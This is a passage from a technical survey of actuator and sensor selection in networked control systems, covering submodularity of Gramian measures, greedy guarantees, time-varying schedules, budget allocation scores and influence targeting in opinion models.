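- *Rigid Network Design via Submodular Set Function Optimization* (2015), by Iman Shames and Tyler Summers, is about choosing nodes or links so that a formation of vehicles keeps its shape.
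- *Topology Design for Optimal Network Coherence* (2015), by Summers, Shames, Lygeros and Florian Dörfler, is about adding links so that noise disturbs a consensus process less.
- *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort*, by Tzoumas and colleagues, originally claimed that tr((W + εI)⁻¹) is supermodular for small ε. Olshevsky's six-state system contradicts this.

In a later version of the third paper, Tzoumas and colleagues replace the trace with the log determinant, so the placement method described in the previous section keeps its guarantee. One part of a corollary in the original paper by Summers and colleagues is also false, although the correction does not mention it. The corollary extends Theorem 5 to tr((CW_S C')⁻¹) for a weight matrix C, and setting C = I gives Theorem 5 itself, which is false.

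The claim also appeared in at least one overview of the field. In May 2016, four months before Olshevsky's paper, Clark and colleagues wrote that the trace of the inverse Gramian is decreasing and supermodular in the set of inputs. They also listed a supermodularity theorem for the energy of a single transfer between two states when each actuator drives one node. Such claims also need care. In the example with a, b and c, the energy needed to move only the first state by one unit is 1 with the base actuators. Adding b lowers this energy by 0.01 if a is absent and by 0.985 if a is already present.

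Statisticians already knew of a similar failure in experimental design, where one chooses experiments to reduce the variance of a model's estimated parameters. One standard criterion has the same form as the reduction in tr(W⁻¹) when A = −½I, with prior knowledge about the parameters taking the place of the base actuators. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) credits Andreas Krause and co-authors with showing in 2008 that this criterion is not submodular in general.

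Olshevsky also left open what the best possible guarantee is for finding the fewest actuators that keep the average control energy below a limit, a question the false theorem had seemed to settle. The best possible guarantee for full controllability was already known. A 2026 survey by Dutta and colleagues lists the average control energy among the measures that are neither submodular nor supermodular.

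### Measuring how far a function is from submodular

Greedy selection may still work well for a function with a few mild violations of diminishing returns. Two numbers make this precise. Let f(S) be the gain from adding the set S to the base actuators, which here is the reduction in tr(W⁻¹).

The *submodularity ratio* γ compares the gains of a group's members, each added alone, with the gain of the whole group. It is the largest number for which

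Σ [f(S ∪ {ω}) − f(S)] ≥ γ [f(S ∪ Ω) − f(S)]

for all sets S and Ω, where the sum runs over the members ω of Ω that are not in S. For a function that never decreases, γ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the function is submodular. Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced this ratio in 2011 to explain why greedy methods do well at choosing variables for a regression.

The *curvature* α is the largest fraction of its gain that an element can lose when others are added first. Formally, it is the smallest number for which an element's gain when added to a set is always at least 1 − α times its gain when added to any subset of that set. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0 exactly when the function is supermodular, meaning that an element's gain never shrinks as the set grows.

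The 1978 proof needs only a small change to work with γ. The gains from adding each member of the best set separately to the current set sum to at least γ times the remaining gap, so each greedy step closes at least γ/k of that gap, instead of 1/k. After k steps, at most e^(−γ) of the initial gap remains, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the possible gain.

Bian and colleagues sharpened this by including the curvature. They proved that greedy selection achieves at least

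(1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ))

of the best possible gain. Their proof sets up a linear program for each way in which the greedy set can overlap the best set, and shows that the worst case is no overlap at all. For every pair of values of γ and α they construct a function on which greedy selection can do no better than the exact form of the bound for k choices, so nobody can improve it without using other information about the function.

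| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| γ = 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| γ = 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10% |

The top left entry is the 1978 guarantee. When γ is small, a favourable curvature hardly improves the guarantee, but selecting more elements does. If greedy selection chooses k/γ elements instead of k, it is again guaranteed at least 63 percent of what the best k elements achieve.

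In the example with a, b and c, γ is 0.04, because a and b save 0.020 each separately but 1.005 together. The curvature is almost 1, because c saves almost nothing once a and b are in place. The formula guarantees 4 percent of the possible saving, and greedy selection achieves 22 percent, or 6 percent with the weaker version of c. For the five-state system in the correction, γ is at most 0.77, because actuators 2 and 4 save 127 and 95 separately but 289 together.

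Like the 1978 guarantee, this one covers only the improvement over the starting set, which here is the reduction in energy. Suppose the base actuators give a tr(W⁻¹) of 1,000 and the best additions would reduce it to 10. Achieving about 63 percent of that reduction leaves it at about 374, which is 37 times the optimum. This factor can be larger when the base actuators are weaker.

Later work on actuator schedules that change over time relies on a similar weakened property, as in *Sparse Actuator Scheduling for Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) and *Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical System Control Using Sparse Inputs With Time-Varying Support* (2025).

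### A bound for the average control energy

Calculating γ exactly means checking every pair of subsets, which takes even longer than trying every set of actuators. A designer therefore needs a lower bound on γ that is easier to compute. Summers and Kamgarpour derived one from the eigenvalues of the Gramian in *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017).

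Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian with only the base actuators in use, and let L be the largest eigenvalue with every candidate in use. Suppose that adding some group of candidates raises the eigenvalues, in order of size, from λ_i to μ_i. The saving is

Σ (1/λ_i − 1/μ_i) = Σ (μ_i − λ_i)/(λ_i μ_i)

Adding actuators never lowers an eigenvalue, so every term is at least zero. Each denominator lies between m² and L², and the numerators sum to the total trace of the added actuators' Gramians. The reduction is therefore at least that trace divided by L² and at most that trace divided by m².

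Now compare a group of r candidates with its members. Added separately, they save at least r times the smallest candidate trace divided by L². Added together, they save at most r times the largest candidate trace divided by m². Hence

γ ≥ (smallest trace / largest trace) × (m/L)²

This is always positive, so greedy selection on the average control energy has some guarantee whenever base actuators are in place. But the guarantee can be tiny. With m = 0.01, L = 10 and a trace ratio of one half, the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which guarantees only about one two-millionth of the possible saving. Summers and Kamgarpour report that even moderately sized networks usually have several very small eigenvalues, so these values are not extreme.

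The bound is loose partly because the derivation treats every direction as if it were both the hardest and the easiest to reach. In the example with a, b and c, the bound gives about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, while the true ratio is 0.04. The trace ratio is also unnecessary. Traces add, so the group's total trace is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving γ ≥ (m/L)². This doubles the bound in the numerical example to 10⁻⁶, which is still useless in practice.

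Summers and Kamgarpour define m slightly differently, as the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian after any one candidate has joined the base actuators. Their bound on γ still holds with this definition, but their bound on the curvature, α ≤ 1 − (smallest trace / largest trace) × (m/L)², can fail. The first candidate is added when only the base actuators are present, and the smallest eigenvalue can then be below their m. Suppose there is a single state, the base actuators contribute 0.1 to the Gramian, and two candidates contribute 1 each. Whichever candidate joins first lowers the trace of the inverse Gramian by 9.09, and the other then lowers it by 0.43, so α is 0.95, while their formula allows at most 0.73. Both bounds are correct if m is taken from the base actuators alone, as above.

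### No general guarantee for the smallest eigenvalue

Summers and Kamgarpour used a similar argument for the worst-case measure. Adding a candidate raises the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian by at least the smallest eigenvalue of the candidate's own Gramian, and by at most the largest. This gives

γ ≥ (smallest eigenvalue of any candidate's Gramian) / (largest eigenvalue of any candidate's Gramian)

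The numerator is zero unless every candidate could control the whole system alone, which they note is an unreasonable requirement for large sparse networks. Base actuators do not help, because the numerator depends only on the candidates' own Gramians.

A better proof could not restore the guarantee in general, because γ can be zero. It is zero in the earlier example where two actuators raise the smallest eigenvalue only when both are present. With three states, greedy selection can fail completely. Let A = −½I, let the base actuators contribute the identity matrix to the Gramian, and let the candidates be one unit actuator along each axis plus a duplicate of the first. The best three candidates raise the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 2. But every candidate's gain is zero in the first two rounds, so greedy selection may take the first actuator and its duplicate. No third choice can then raise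 the smallest eigenvalue.

### Tests on random networks

Summers and Kamgarpour also estimated γ and α for the average control energy by sampling. They generated three types of 50-node network with random link strengths and drew 5,000 random pairs of subsets for each type. None of the pairs violated the inequality that defines submodularity, so they estimated γ as 1 for every type.

| Network type | Estimated γ | Largest sampled α | Average sampled α |
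|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi (links placed at random) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.010 |
| Barabási–Albert (a few highly connected hubs) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.009 |
| L-shaped mesh | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

They point out that a curvature of 0.01 would guarantee 99.5 percent of the optimum for a submodular function. However, the theorem requires the largest curvature over all subsets, not the average. Even if γ is 1, the largest sampled curvatures limit the guarantee to 71, 73 and 63 percent for the three types of network.

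Sampling cannot prove submodularity, although a single violating pair would disprove it. If more than 0.06 percent of all pairs violated the inequality, 5,000 independent draws would include at least one violation about 95 percent of the time, so violations are probably rare. But 50 candidates have about 10³⁰ pairs of subsets, and 0.06 percent of these is still more than 10²⁶. The worst pair determines γ, so the sampled value is only an upper bound.

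The sample may also miss the sets that matter most. Greedy selection of ten actuators considers only sets of ten or fewer. If every subset is equally likely to be sampled, a typical one contains about 25 of the 50 candidates, and only about one in 84,000 contains ten or fewer. In larger sets, redundancy among the actuators can hide the effect of a pair like a and b, whose members are valuable only together.

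Bian and colleagues proved that their guarantee also holds with a less demanding version of γ, which considers only the sets that greedy selection produces at each step and groups of exactly k candidates. In their experimental design tests on 14 samples from a Boston housing data set, this version was close to 1 and greedy selection was nearly optimal. But calculating it exactly requires scoring every set of k candidates, which already identifies the best set without greedy selection.

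Comparing greedy selection directly with the optimum is more informative where it is feasible. Summers and Kamgarpour generated 500 networks of each of several types, with 16 nodes and a budget of four actuators, so each network had only 1,820 possible sets to check. On average, greedy selection achieved more than 90 percent of the best value for both the average control energy and the smallest eigenvalue, and in many cases it found the best set. This is good evidence that greedy selection usually works on small random networks. It is weaker evidence for engineered systems, which may include actuators with opposing side effects by design. An average over 500 networks can also hide a few on which greedy selection did badly.

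## 2018 to 2026: schedules that change over time and weights instead of yes-or-no choices

In the problems so far, the designer chooses a set of actuators once and uses each at full strength. A *schedule* lets the set of active actuators change at every time step, and a *weighting* lets the designer divide a fixed budget of strength among all the candidates. Gramians still add in both cases, so the log determinant keeps its diminishing returns over schedules. With weights, the average control energy becomes easy to optimize, even though it is not supermodular.

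### Actuator-time pairs

Schedules suit devices that share a limited resource or wear out with use. The 2026 survey by Ballotta and colleagues gives as examples a wireless network that can carry only a few commands at a time and wind turbines, where constant adjustment stresses the machinery.

A schedule can also control some systems that no fixed set of the same size can. Suppose ten water tanks each have a pump that can add or remove water, their levels don't otherwise change, and there is only enough power to run one pump at a time. Always running the same pump changes only one level, but running a different pump at each step can set all ten levels in ten steps.

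Work on schedules mostly uses discrete time, where x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). A unit push through actuator j at step k adds b_j to the next state. By the end of a horizon of T steps, the system's own dynamics have turned this push into the vector v = A^(T−k−1) b_j. The Gramian of a schedule is therefore

W = Σ vv', over the pairs (k, j) in the schedule

Scheduling is thus the old selection problem with mT candidates instead of m, one for each actuator at each step. The number of possible schedules grows quickly. With ten actuators, ten steps and at most two active actuators per step, there are 56 options at each step and about 3 × 10¹⁷ schedules.

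### Approximating the full Gramian

Michael Athans studied time-varying selection as early as 1972. In *Deterministic and Randomized Actuator Scheduling With Guaranteed Performance Bounds*, Jadbabaie, Olshevsky and Siami (2018) looked for a schedule that performs almost as well as using every actuator all the time, rather than the best schedule of a given size.

Their method comes from graph sparsification, which replaces a dense network with a sparse one and gives its links new weights. The matrix that describes such a network is a sum with one term per link, just as the Gramian is a sum with one term per actuator-time pair. Multiplying every vector v by W^(−1/2), where W is the full Gramian, turns the full sum into the identity matrix. The method then selects a few of these terms and weights them so that their sum stays close to the identity.

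The algorithm adds one pair at a time. It keeps a lower barrier beneath the smallest eigenvalue of the running sum and an upper barrier above the largest. At each step it raises both barriers and picks a pair and a weight that keep all the eigenvalues between them. With n states and an average of d active actuators per step, the resulting Gramian W_s satisfies

(1 − ε)W ≤ W_s ≤ (1 + ε)W, where ε = 2/(√(dT/n) + √(n/(dT)))

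With 50 states, 50 actuators, 1,000 steps and an average of five active actuators per step, dT/n is 100 and ε is 2/10.1, or about 0.2. Reaching any state then takes at most 25 percent more energy than with all 50 actuators running. Because the bound covers every direction, the same schedule does well on the average control energy, the worst-case measure and the reachable volume, so the designer does not have to choose one of these measures first.

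However, weighted schedules can use more energy than the formula counts. A weight on a pair means that an amplifier multiplies the signal before it reaches the actuator, and the formula counts the signal's energy before amplification. Suppose there are 50 tanks like the ones above, with one pump each. Each pump runs in only 100 of the 1,000 steps, so its squared gain has to average about ten in those steps to make up for the missing ones. The pumps then deliver about ten times as much energy as they would if all of them ran throughout.

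Jadbabaie and colleagues also give a bound for schedules without amplification. All their measures of energy increase by at most a factor of

((1 + √(m/d)) / (1 − √(n/(dT))))²

where m is the number of actuators. In the example this factor is 21.4, compared with an actual factor of ten for the tanks. A constant number of active actuators can therefore match the full set only if the designer is free to amplify them.

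Another of their results avoids amplification by splitting the pairs into groups. The *leverage score* of a pair is v'W⁻¹v, the energy that the full set of actuators needs to reach the state v. A pair with a low score is easy to replace. If all the scores are low, the pairs can be divided into two groups that each have close to half of the full Gramian. This follows from the theorem that Adam Marcus, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava used to settle the Kadison–Singer problem. Their proof shows that the division exists but does not construct it.

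The budget d is an average because some systems need many actuators at once. If A = 0, for example, only the last input affects the final state, so every state variable needs an actuator at the last step.

### At most s actuators at every step

If a communication link can carry only two commands per step, capacity left unused in one step can't be used in another, so the schedule needs a hard limit of s active actuators at every step. According to the survey by Ballotta and colleagues, control is possible under such a limit exactly when the system is controllable without it and s is at least one and at least n − rank(A). The rank matters because A wipes out n − rank(A) dimensions of the state at every step, so only the last input can set the state in those dimensions.

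If A is invertible and the actuators together can control the system, using one actuator at a time is therefore enough. This covers every linear model obtained by sampling a continuous system at regular intervals h, because the matrix exp(Ah) is always invertible. However, using one actuator at a time takes more time and energy, and controlling a system with n states takes at least n steps.

The hard limit defines a *matroid*, which is a collection of items with a rule for which sets of them are allowed. The empty set must be allowed, and so must every subset of an allowed set. Also, if one allowed set is larger than another, some item found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another allowed set. A limit of s pairs per step meets this last condition because the larger schedule must use more pairs than the smaller one at some step, so the smaller one has room to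 add one of those pairs at that step.

For a monotone submodular score, greedy selection under a matroid constraint achieves at least half of the best possible gain. This guarantee is weaker than the usual 63 percent because an early choice can block a better one for the same time step.

A two-state system shows how badly this can turn out. Let x₁(k+1) = x₂(k) and x₂(k+1) = 0 when there is no input, and let the actuators be b₁ = (2, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). One actuator is allowed at each of two steps.

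| Step | Effect of actuator 1 on the final state | Effect of actuator 2 on the final state |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Last | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |

Using actuator 2 at both steps controls the system. Greedy selection instead starts with actuator 1 at the last step, because that choice has the strongest effect. The last step is then taken, and no actuator used at the first step can reach the second state. With log det(W + εI) as the score and ε = 10⁻⁶, greedy selection gains 15.4 out of a possible 27.6. This satisfies the guarantee of one half, but the system is uncontrollable.

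Ballotta, Joseph and Thete (2024), in *Pointwise-Sparse Actuator Scheduling for Linear Systems With Controllability Guarantee*, found the same kind of dead end in a system with five states and seven actuators. Only actuator 4 could set the fifth state, and only at the last step, but greedy selection gave that step to actuator 7. Their method first works out which directions each step has to supply and reserves actuators for them. It then uses the rest of the budget greedily, and an optional random search swaps actuators to lower the energy further.

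*Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical System Control Using Sparse Inputs With Time-Varying Support* reports a case in which this method fails too, and gives another method for systems whose actuators can together push every state directly. In such systems, any direction available at one step is also available at every later step. The new method therefore starts with the first step, where the choice is narrowest, and adds only pairs that increase the rank. In the two-state example, it chooses actuator 2 at the first step and again at the last. It needs n/s steps, rounded up, which is the fewest possible.

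In a test with 20 states and at most two active actuators, the new method found a controllable schedule and both versions of the 2024 method failed. With three active actuators, all three succeeded, but the logarithm of tr(W⁻¹) was 6.1 for the new method and 10.0 for the other two.

In the simulations in *Sparse Actuator Scheduling for Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical Systems*, with 50 actuators and between 20 and 80 states, the average control energy was roughly inversely proportional to the share of actuators that were active, so using a fifth of them took about five times the energy. In a separate test on 500 random networks of 20 nodes, schedules with ten active actuators per step needed nearly as little energy as the full set, and less than a fixed set of ten.

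### Do schedules have diminishing returns?

Recent publications differ on whether Gramian-based measures are submodular or supermodular functions of a schedule. *Sparse Actuator Scheduling for Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical Systems* calls its cost, tr((W + εI)⁻¹), supermodular in one sentence, but its formal result shows only that the cost is approximately supermodular. The 2025 follow-up uses tr(W⁻¹), without the εI term, on top of a base schedule that already makes the system controllable, and again proves only approximate supermodularity. In their October 2026 survey, Ballotta and colleagues write that nobody has proved or disproved either property for the common Gramian measures.

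The older proofs for the main measures also apply to schedules. The proof for the log determinant requires only that the Gramian be a sum of positive semidefinite contributions, one for each item chosen, and an item can be either an actuator or an actuator-time pair. So log det(W + εI) is submodular over schedules, as is log det W when items are added to a base schedule. For the same reason, the rank is submodular and the trace is modular.

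The negative results also hold for schedules. If A = I, a push has the same effect on the final state whenever it occurs, so schedules can reproduce any of the earlier examples in which the Gramian was the sum of bb', including the one with two actuators that cancel each other's side effects. Hence tr(W⁻¹) is not supermodular over schedules, and adding a very small εI does not change this. Jadbabaie and colleagues had already classified the measures this way in 2018, with the volume and the trace as submodular but not the average or worst-case energy.

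The survey's caution applies better to sensor scheduling. The score there is the uncertainty of an estimate that the system updates at every step, and noise enters between updates, so the sensors' contributions do not simply add. Syed Talha Jawaid and Stephen Smith found counterexamples to submodularity in 2015, even for the log determinant.

The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of objective. The two papers on average energy use a number α to measure how close the objective is to supermodular. It is the smallest ratio of the reduction from adding a pair to a smaller set to the reduction from adding it to a larger one. Greedy selection then achieves at least α/2 of the possible reduction. In the 2024 paper, the lower bound on α is ε divided by the largest eigenvalue of W + εI. With 20 states, ε = 10⁻⁶ and a largest eigenvalue of one, the objective starts at 20 million and the guaranteed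 reduction is about 10. The 2025 version replaces ε with the smallest eigenvalue of the base schedule's Gramian, which is better but can still be tiny. With the log determinant and a base schedule, greedy selection is guaranteed half of the possible gain if the number of pairs is limited at every step, and 63 percent if only the total is limited.

The Gramian measures the energy needed to move the state from rest to a target, but not how the state behaves along the way. Some designers want to keep the state near a set point throughout, at a low total cost. For this problem, the survey describes a 2023 method by Junjie Jiao and co-authors that lets each actuator run at any fraction between zero and one at each step. The relaxed problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. An algorithm then turns the fractions back into yes-or-no choices, though the fractions are also useful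 as they are.

### Dividing a budget among all the actuators

Sato and Terasaki imagine an actuator at every node of a network and divide one unit of budget among them. Node i receives a share p_i, and its input column is multiplied by √p_i, so that

W(p) = Σ p_i W_i, with every p_i ≥ 0 and Σ p_i = 1

The shares that maximize log det W(p) are the *volumetric controllability scores* of the nodes. The shares that minimize tr(W(p)⁻¹) are their *average energy controllability scores*.

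Both problems are convex. To see this for the log determinant, move the shares along a straight line, so that the Gramian changes at a constant rate H. The second derivative of log det W along the line is

−tr(W⁻¹HW⁻¹H) = −tr(G²), where G = W^(−1/2) H W^(−1/2)

G is symmetric, so tr(G²) is the sum of its squared eigenvalues and cannot be negative. The log determinant is therefore concave in the shares, and any local maximum is global. A similar calculation shows that tr(W⁻¹) is convex. It is not supermodular, but that was a problem only because each actuator had to be either included or left out.

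The optimum is unique if every change in the shares changes the Gramian, since G is then never zero. This condition always holds for a stable system with one actuator per node. If a change x in the shares produced H = 0, then x would also be zero by the Lyapunov equation AH + HA' = −diag(x).

For unstable systems the optimum may not be unique. Sato and Terasaki give the example of an undamped oscillator with two states and a horizon of half a cycle. In that time the rotation spreads the effect of either actuator evenly over all directions, so the two Gramians are identical and every division of the budget is equally good.

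The earlier two-state example, with candidate actuators b₁ = (3, 0), b₂ = (2.9, 0.1) and b₃ = (0, 1), illustrates the shares.

| Measure | Share of b₁ | Share of b₂ | Share of b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log determinant | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average control energy | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

The near-duplicate b₂ receives none of the budget under any of the measures. Minimizing the average control energy puts most of the budget on the weakest actuator, b₃, because most of the energy goes to the direction that only b₃ moves well.

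An optimum for the log determinant can be confirmed from tr(W⁻¹W_i), the rate at which the score rises with the share of actuator i. The average of these rates, weighted by the actuators' shares, is always n. At the optimum, the rate equals n for every actuator with a nonzero share and is at most n for the others. Here it is 2 for b₁ and b₃ and 1.89 for b₂.

The optimal shares also limit how good a yes-or-no selection can be. Using k actuators at full strength is the same as giving each a share of 1/k and multiplying the Gramian by k, so the determinant for any set of k actuators is at most kⁿ times the determinant at the optimal shares. In the example, the optimal shares give 2.25, so no pair can exceed 4 × 2.25 = 9. The pair {1, 3} reaches exactly 9, which proves it is the best pair without checking the others. The bound is not always this tight, but a designer can compute it even for networks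 where checking every set is impossible.

Sato and Terasaki calculate the scores with a projected gradient method, which starts from equal shares and moves them in the direction that improves the score fastest. It then replaces the result with the nearest shares that are nonnegative and sum to one, and shortens the step if the score has not improved enough. They prove that the method converges to the optimum. For 400 nodes it took 14 seconds, while a standard interior-point method took an hour and a half. For 1,000 nodes it took 73 seconds, and the interior-point method had not finished after a day.

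They tested the scores on the ten-node network in which the older volume-based centrality had ranked the best-connected node last. Both new scores ranked that node first, with shares of 0.36 and 0.24, and gave zero to the three nodes that influence no others. The new scores avoid the older problem because they measure what each node adds to the rest of the network rather than what it could do alone.

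A good actuator can still receive a low share. In the three-actuator example, b₂ receives nothing even though it is almost as good as b₁. According to *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, the volumetric score gives every node the same share whenever the matrix A is symmetric, as in a network whose links are equally strong in both directions. A hub in such a network therefore scores no higher than a node at the edge.

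### Chosen targets and errors in the model

The same paper extends the scores to cases where only some nodes accept inputs and only some outcomes matter. It replaces each Gramian W_i with CW_iC', where the rows of C pick out the target variables, and then optimizes the shares as before. The inputs and targets can be different nodes, or groups of nodes.

Narrowing the targets can change the best allocation completely, and even with symmetric links the shares no longer have to be equal. When several allocations are optimal, they all produce the same Gramian for the targets, so a designer who only wants good control can use any of them. Uniqueness matters more to someone who uses the shares to rank nodes.

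Testing a single horizon is often enough to establish that the optimum is unique. The Gramians can be written as power series in the horizon, so if they pass a rank test at one horizon, they can fail it only at isolated others. The oscillator's half cycle is one of these exceptions, and a slightly longer or shorter horizon makes the optimum unique. When each target node has its own actuator, the optimum is unique at almost every horizon for any matrix A.

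Because real models contain errors, the paper also bounds the loss in performance when a designer uses approximate Gramians. In the basic argument, if the approximate Gramian is within a fraction δ of the true one in every direction, for every allocation, then the allocation that is best for the approximate model needs at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the lowest possible average control energy. With errors of 10 percent, this factor is 1.22.

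The shares can be far less stable than the performance. Suppose b₂ in the example is really (3.1, 0.1) instead of (2.9, 0.1), an error of about 7 percent. Maximizing the log determinant now gives half the budget to b₂ and nothing to b₁, the reverse of the earlier result. But a designer who had kept the old shares would lose only about 3 percent of the reachable area. An engineer can therefore trust the allocation to work well even when the model is slightly wrong, but a researcher who uses the shares to identify the most important nodes should first check how sensitive they are to small changes in the model.

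One approximation in the paper drops every node that is not a target. Its error depends on how strongly the dropped nodes interact with the rest and on how fast the system's states can grow. On brain networks from 88 people, the reduced model gave accurate scores at short horizons, but at longer horizons its accuracy differed markedly between the volumetric and average energy scores.

### Very long horizons

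A finite horizon suits a task with a deadline. Without a deadline, the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and if the system is not stable, the Gramian grows without limit as the horizon gets longer. Umezu and Sato (2026), in *Infinite-horizon controllability scores for linear time-invariant systems*, solve this by dividing only the components that do not decay by their rates of growth. For the log determinant, this rescaling changes the score of every allocation by the same amount, so the best shares stay the same and the calculation has a finite limit. For the average control energy, they adjust the formula to undo the rescaling at any finite horizon.

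The two scores divide the budget differently as the horizon T grows. For example, a system might have two separate states, one decaying at rate 1 and the other growing at rate 1, each with its own actuator. Maximizing the log determinant gives each actuator half of the budget at every T. Minimizing the average control energy gives the growing state's actuator e^(−T) times the share of the decaying state's. The growing state amplifies an early push, so moving it over a long horizon takes almost no energy. At T = 10 its actuator receives less than 0.005 percent of the budget, and this share tends to zero as T grows.

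The limiting allocation then leaves the unstable state with no actuator, even though that state most needs control. Umezu and Sato prove that the limiting volumetric score always keeps the whole system controllable, while the limiting average energy score depends only on the decaying components. They illustrate the difference on a directed network with consensus-type dynamics. They also give an example in which the best allocation is unique at every finite horizon, but every allocation is optimal in the limit. The volumetric score is therefore safer for long-term planning in systems that are not stable.

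### Drawing sets at random

In April 2026 Kazma and Taha connected Gramians with *determinantal point processes*, which are rules for drawing a random set of items so that similar items rarely appear together. The rule starts from a matrix L with one row and one column per item. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns that belong to it. For two items i and j, this is

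L_ii L_jj − L_ij²

The first term rewards strong items, and the second penalizes items that resemble each other.

Kazma and Taha take the Gramian with every node in use as this matrix. For the two heated rooms, that Gramian is (1/24) × [8, 4; 4, 8]. Its determinant is a quarter less than the product of its diagonal entries, because heat passes between the rooms and their temperatures tend to move together. The off-diagonal entries thus show which states are hard to move independently.

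With this matrix, the process draws states. Setting L_ij = b_i'b_j makes it draw actuators instead. In the two-state example, the determinant for a pair of actuators then equals the determinant of the pair's Gramian.

| Pair | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| {1, 3} | 9 | 51.4% |
| {2, 3} | 8.41 | 48.1% |

The near-duplicates almost never appear together, while the weakest actuator, b₃, appears in 99.5 percent of draws because it is the only one that moves the second state well.

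The determinants in the table add up to 17.5, the determinant of the Gramian with all three actuators. In general, when each item contributes a single vector, the determinant of the full Gramian is the sum of the determinants over all sets of n items. The log-determinant measure is therefore large when many small sets would each be enough for good control. The probability that an item appears in the draw equals its leverage score, b'W⁻¹b, which also measures how hard a pair is to replace in a schedule.

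The same approach works for schedules with more pairs than states, if the probability of drawing a set S of k pairs is proportional to det W_S. The mean of tr(W_S⁻¹) over the draws is then at most

(M − n + 1)/(k − n + 1)

times its value with all M pairs in use. This follows from counting. The product of det W_S and tr(W_S⁻¹) is a sum of squared volumes over groups of n − 1 vectors in S, while det W_S alone is a sum over groups of n. The ratio compares how many sets of size k contain a given group of each kind.

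In the earlier example with 50 states, 50 actuators and 1,000 steps, M is 50,000, and an average of five active actuators per step makes k equal to 5,000. The factor is then 10.1, less than half the 21.4 that the sparsification method guarantees without amplification. This agrees with the rule from the simulations that using a tenth of the actuators takes about ten times the energy. Some schedule must do at least as well as the mean, but a single draw can be much worse. In the two-state example, the 0.5 percent chance of drawing the near-duplicates contributes almost half of the mean energy. The bound also applies only to the average control energy, and only when the limit is on the total number of pairs.

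## 2012 to 2026: choosing whom to influence in a social network

In a social network, the actuators are people. An advertiser can sponsor a few users to recommend a product, and a campaign can recruit a few to repeat its message. The standard model of how their influence spreads is linear, and the mean opinion it predicts has diminishing returns as the campaign recruits more people. Greedy selection therefore has the 63 percent guarantee when the goal is a high mean opinion, but not when the goal is a majority.

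### Averaging and stubborn agents

In an averaging model, an opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and people repeatedly move toward the opinions of those they listen to. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, derive this behaviour from a cost. Person i, who has d_i neighbours, pays (x_i − x_j)² for disagreeing with each neighbour j and K_i(x_i − s_i)² for departing from an initial opinion s_i. The opinion that minimizes the total is

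x_i(t+1) = (Σ_j x_j(t) + K_i s_i) / (d_i + K_i)

where the sum runs over the neighbours. If K_i is zero for everyone, a connected group usually settles on one shared opinion, an average in which each person's initial view counts in proportion to their number of neighbours. (In a ring with an even number of people, opinions can alternate forever, unless people also give some weight to their own previous opinion.)

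A *stubborn agent* has an infinite K_i and never changes opinion, so it acts on the rest of the network as a fixed input. A single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone else to its view. When several stubborn agents disagree, the group settles into lasting disagreement, and the initial opinions of people with K_i = 0 no longer matter. The leaders in consensus networks, described earlier, work the same way, but there the operator wanted to reduce the effect of noise.

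### Where a random walk ends

At equilibrium, the opinion of each ordinary person (one with K_i = 0) is the average of their neighbours' opinions. A random walk solves these equations. Start at person i, move at each step to a random neighbour of the current person, and stop at the first stubborn agent. In a network where influence runs one way, the walk goes from each listener to someone they listen to. If h_i(k) is the probability of stopping at agent k, then

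x_i = Σ_k h_i(k) s_k

A walk from an ordinary person i first moves to each neighbour with equal probability, then continues as if it had started there. So h_i(k) is the average of its values at i's neighbours, and the same is true of the weighted sum of the s_k. A walk that starts at a stubborn agent stops immediately, so the formula gives that agent's own opinion. The formula therefore satisfies every equilibrium condition.

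No other solution exists. The difference between two solutions would be zero at every stubborn agent, and for everyone else it would equal the average of their neighbours' differences. An ordinary person could have the largest difference only if all their neighbours had it too. Following the links from that person to a stubborn agent shows that the largest difference is zero. The smallest difference is zero by the same argument, so the two solutions are identical.

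The same model covers partial stubbornness, with an imaginary neighbour added for person i who always holds the opinion s_i. The walk moves from person i to this neighbour with probability K_i/(d_i + K_i).

### Why the mean opinion has diminishing returns

*Targeting Influence in a Harmonic Opinion Model* (Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues, 2024) adds opponents, who hold opinion 0. A campaign can turn a limited number of people into stubborn agents with opinion 1. By the formula above, a person's opinion is the probability that a walk from that person reaches one of the campaign's agents before it reaches an opponent.

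If the walk instead continues past the campaign's agents and stops only at an opponent, we can list everyone it visits on the way. The person's opinion is the probability that this list contains at least one of the campaign's agents. A new agent makes a difference to a given list only if that agent is on it and no existing agent is. As the campaign adds agents, fewer lists meet the second condition, so the gain from a new agent never increases. This remains true after averaging over all walks and starting points, so the mean opinion is submodular. It is also monotone, because adding an agent never lowers the probability that a list contains one.

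This has the same structure as the smoke-detector problem, with walks in place of rooms. The argument also holds if existing stubborn agents have opinions between 0 and 1, because intercepting a walk then gains 1 minus the opinion of the agent where the walk would have ended.

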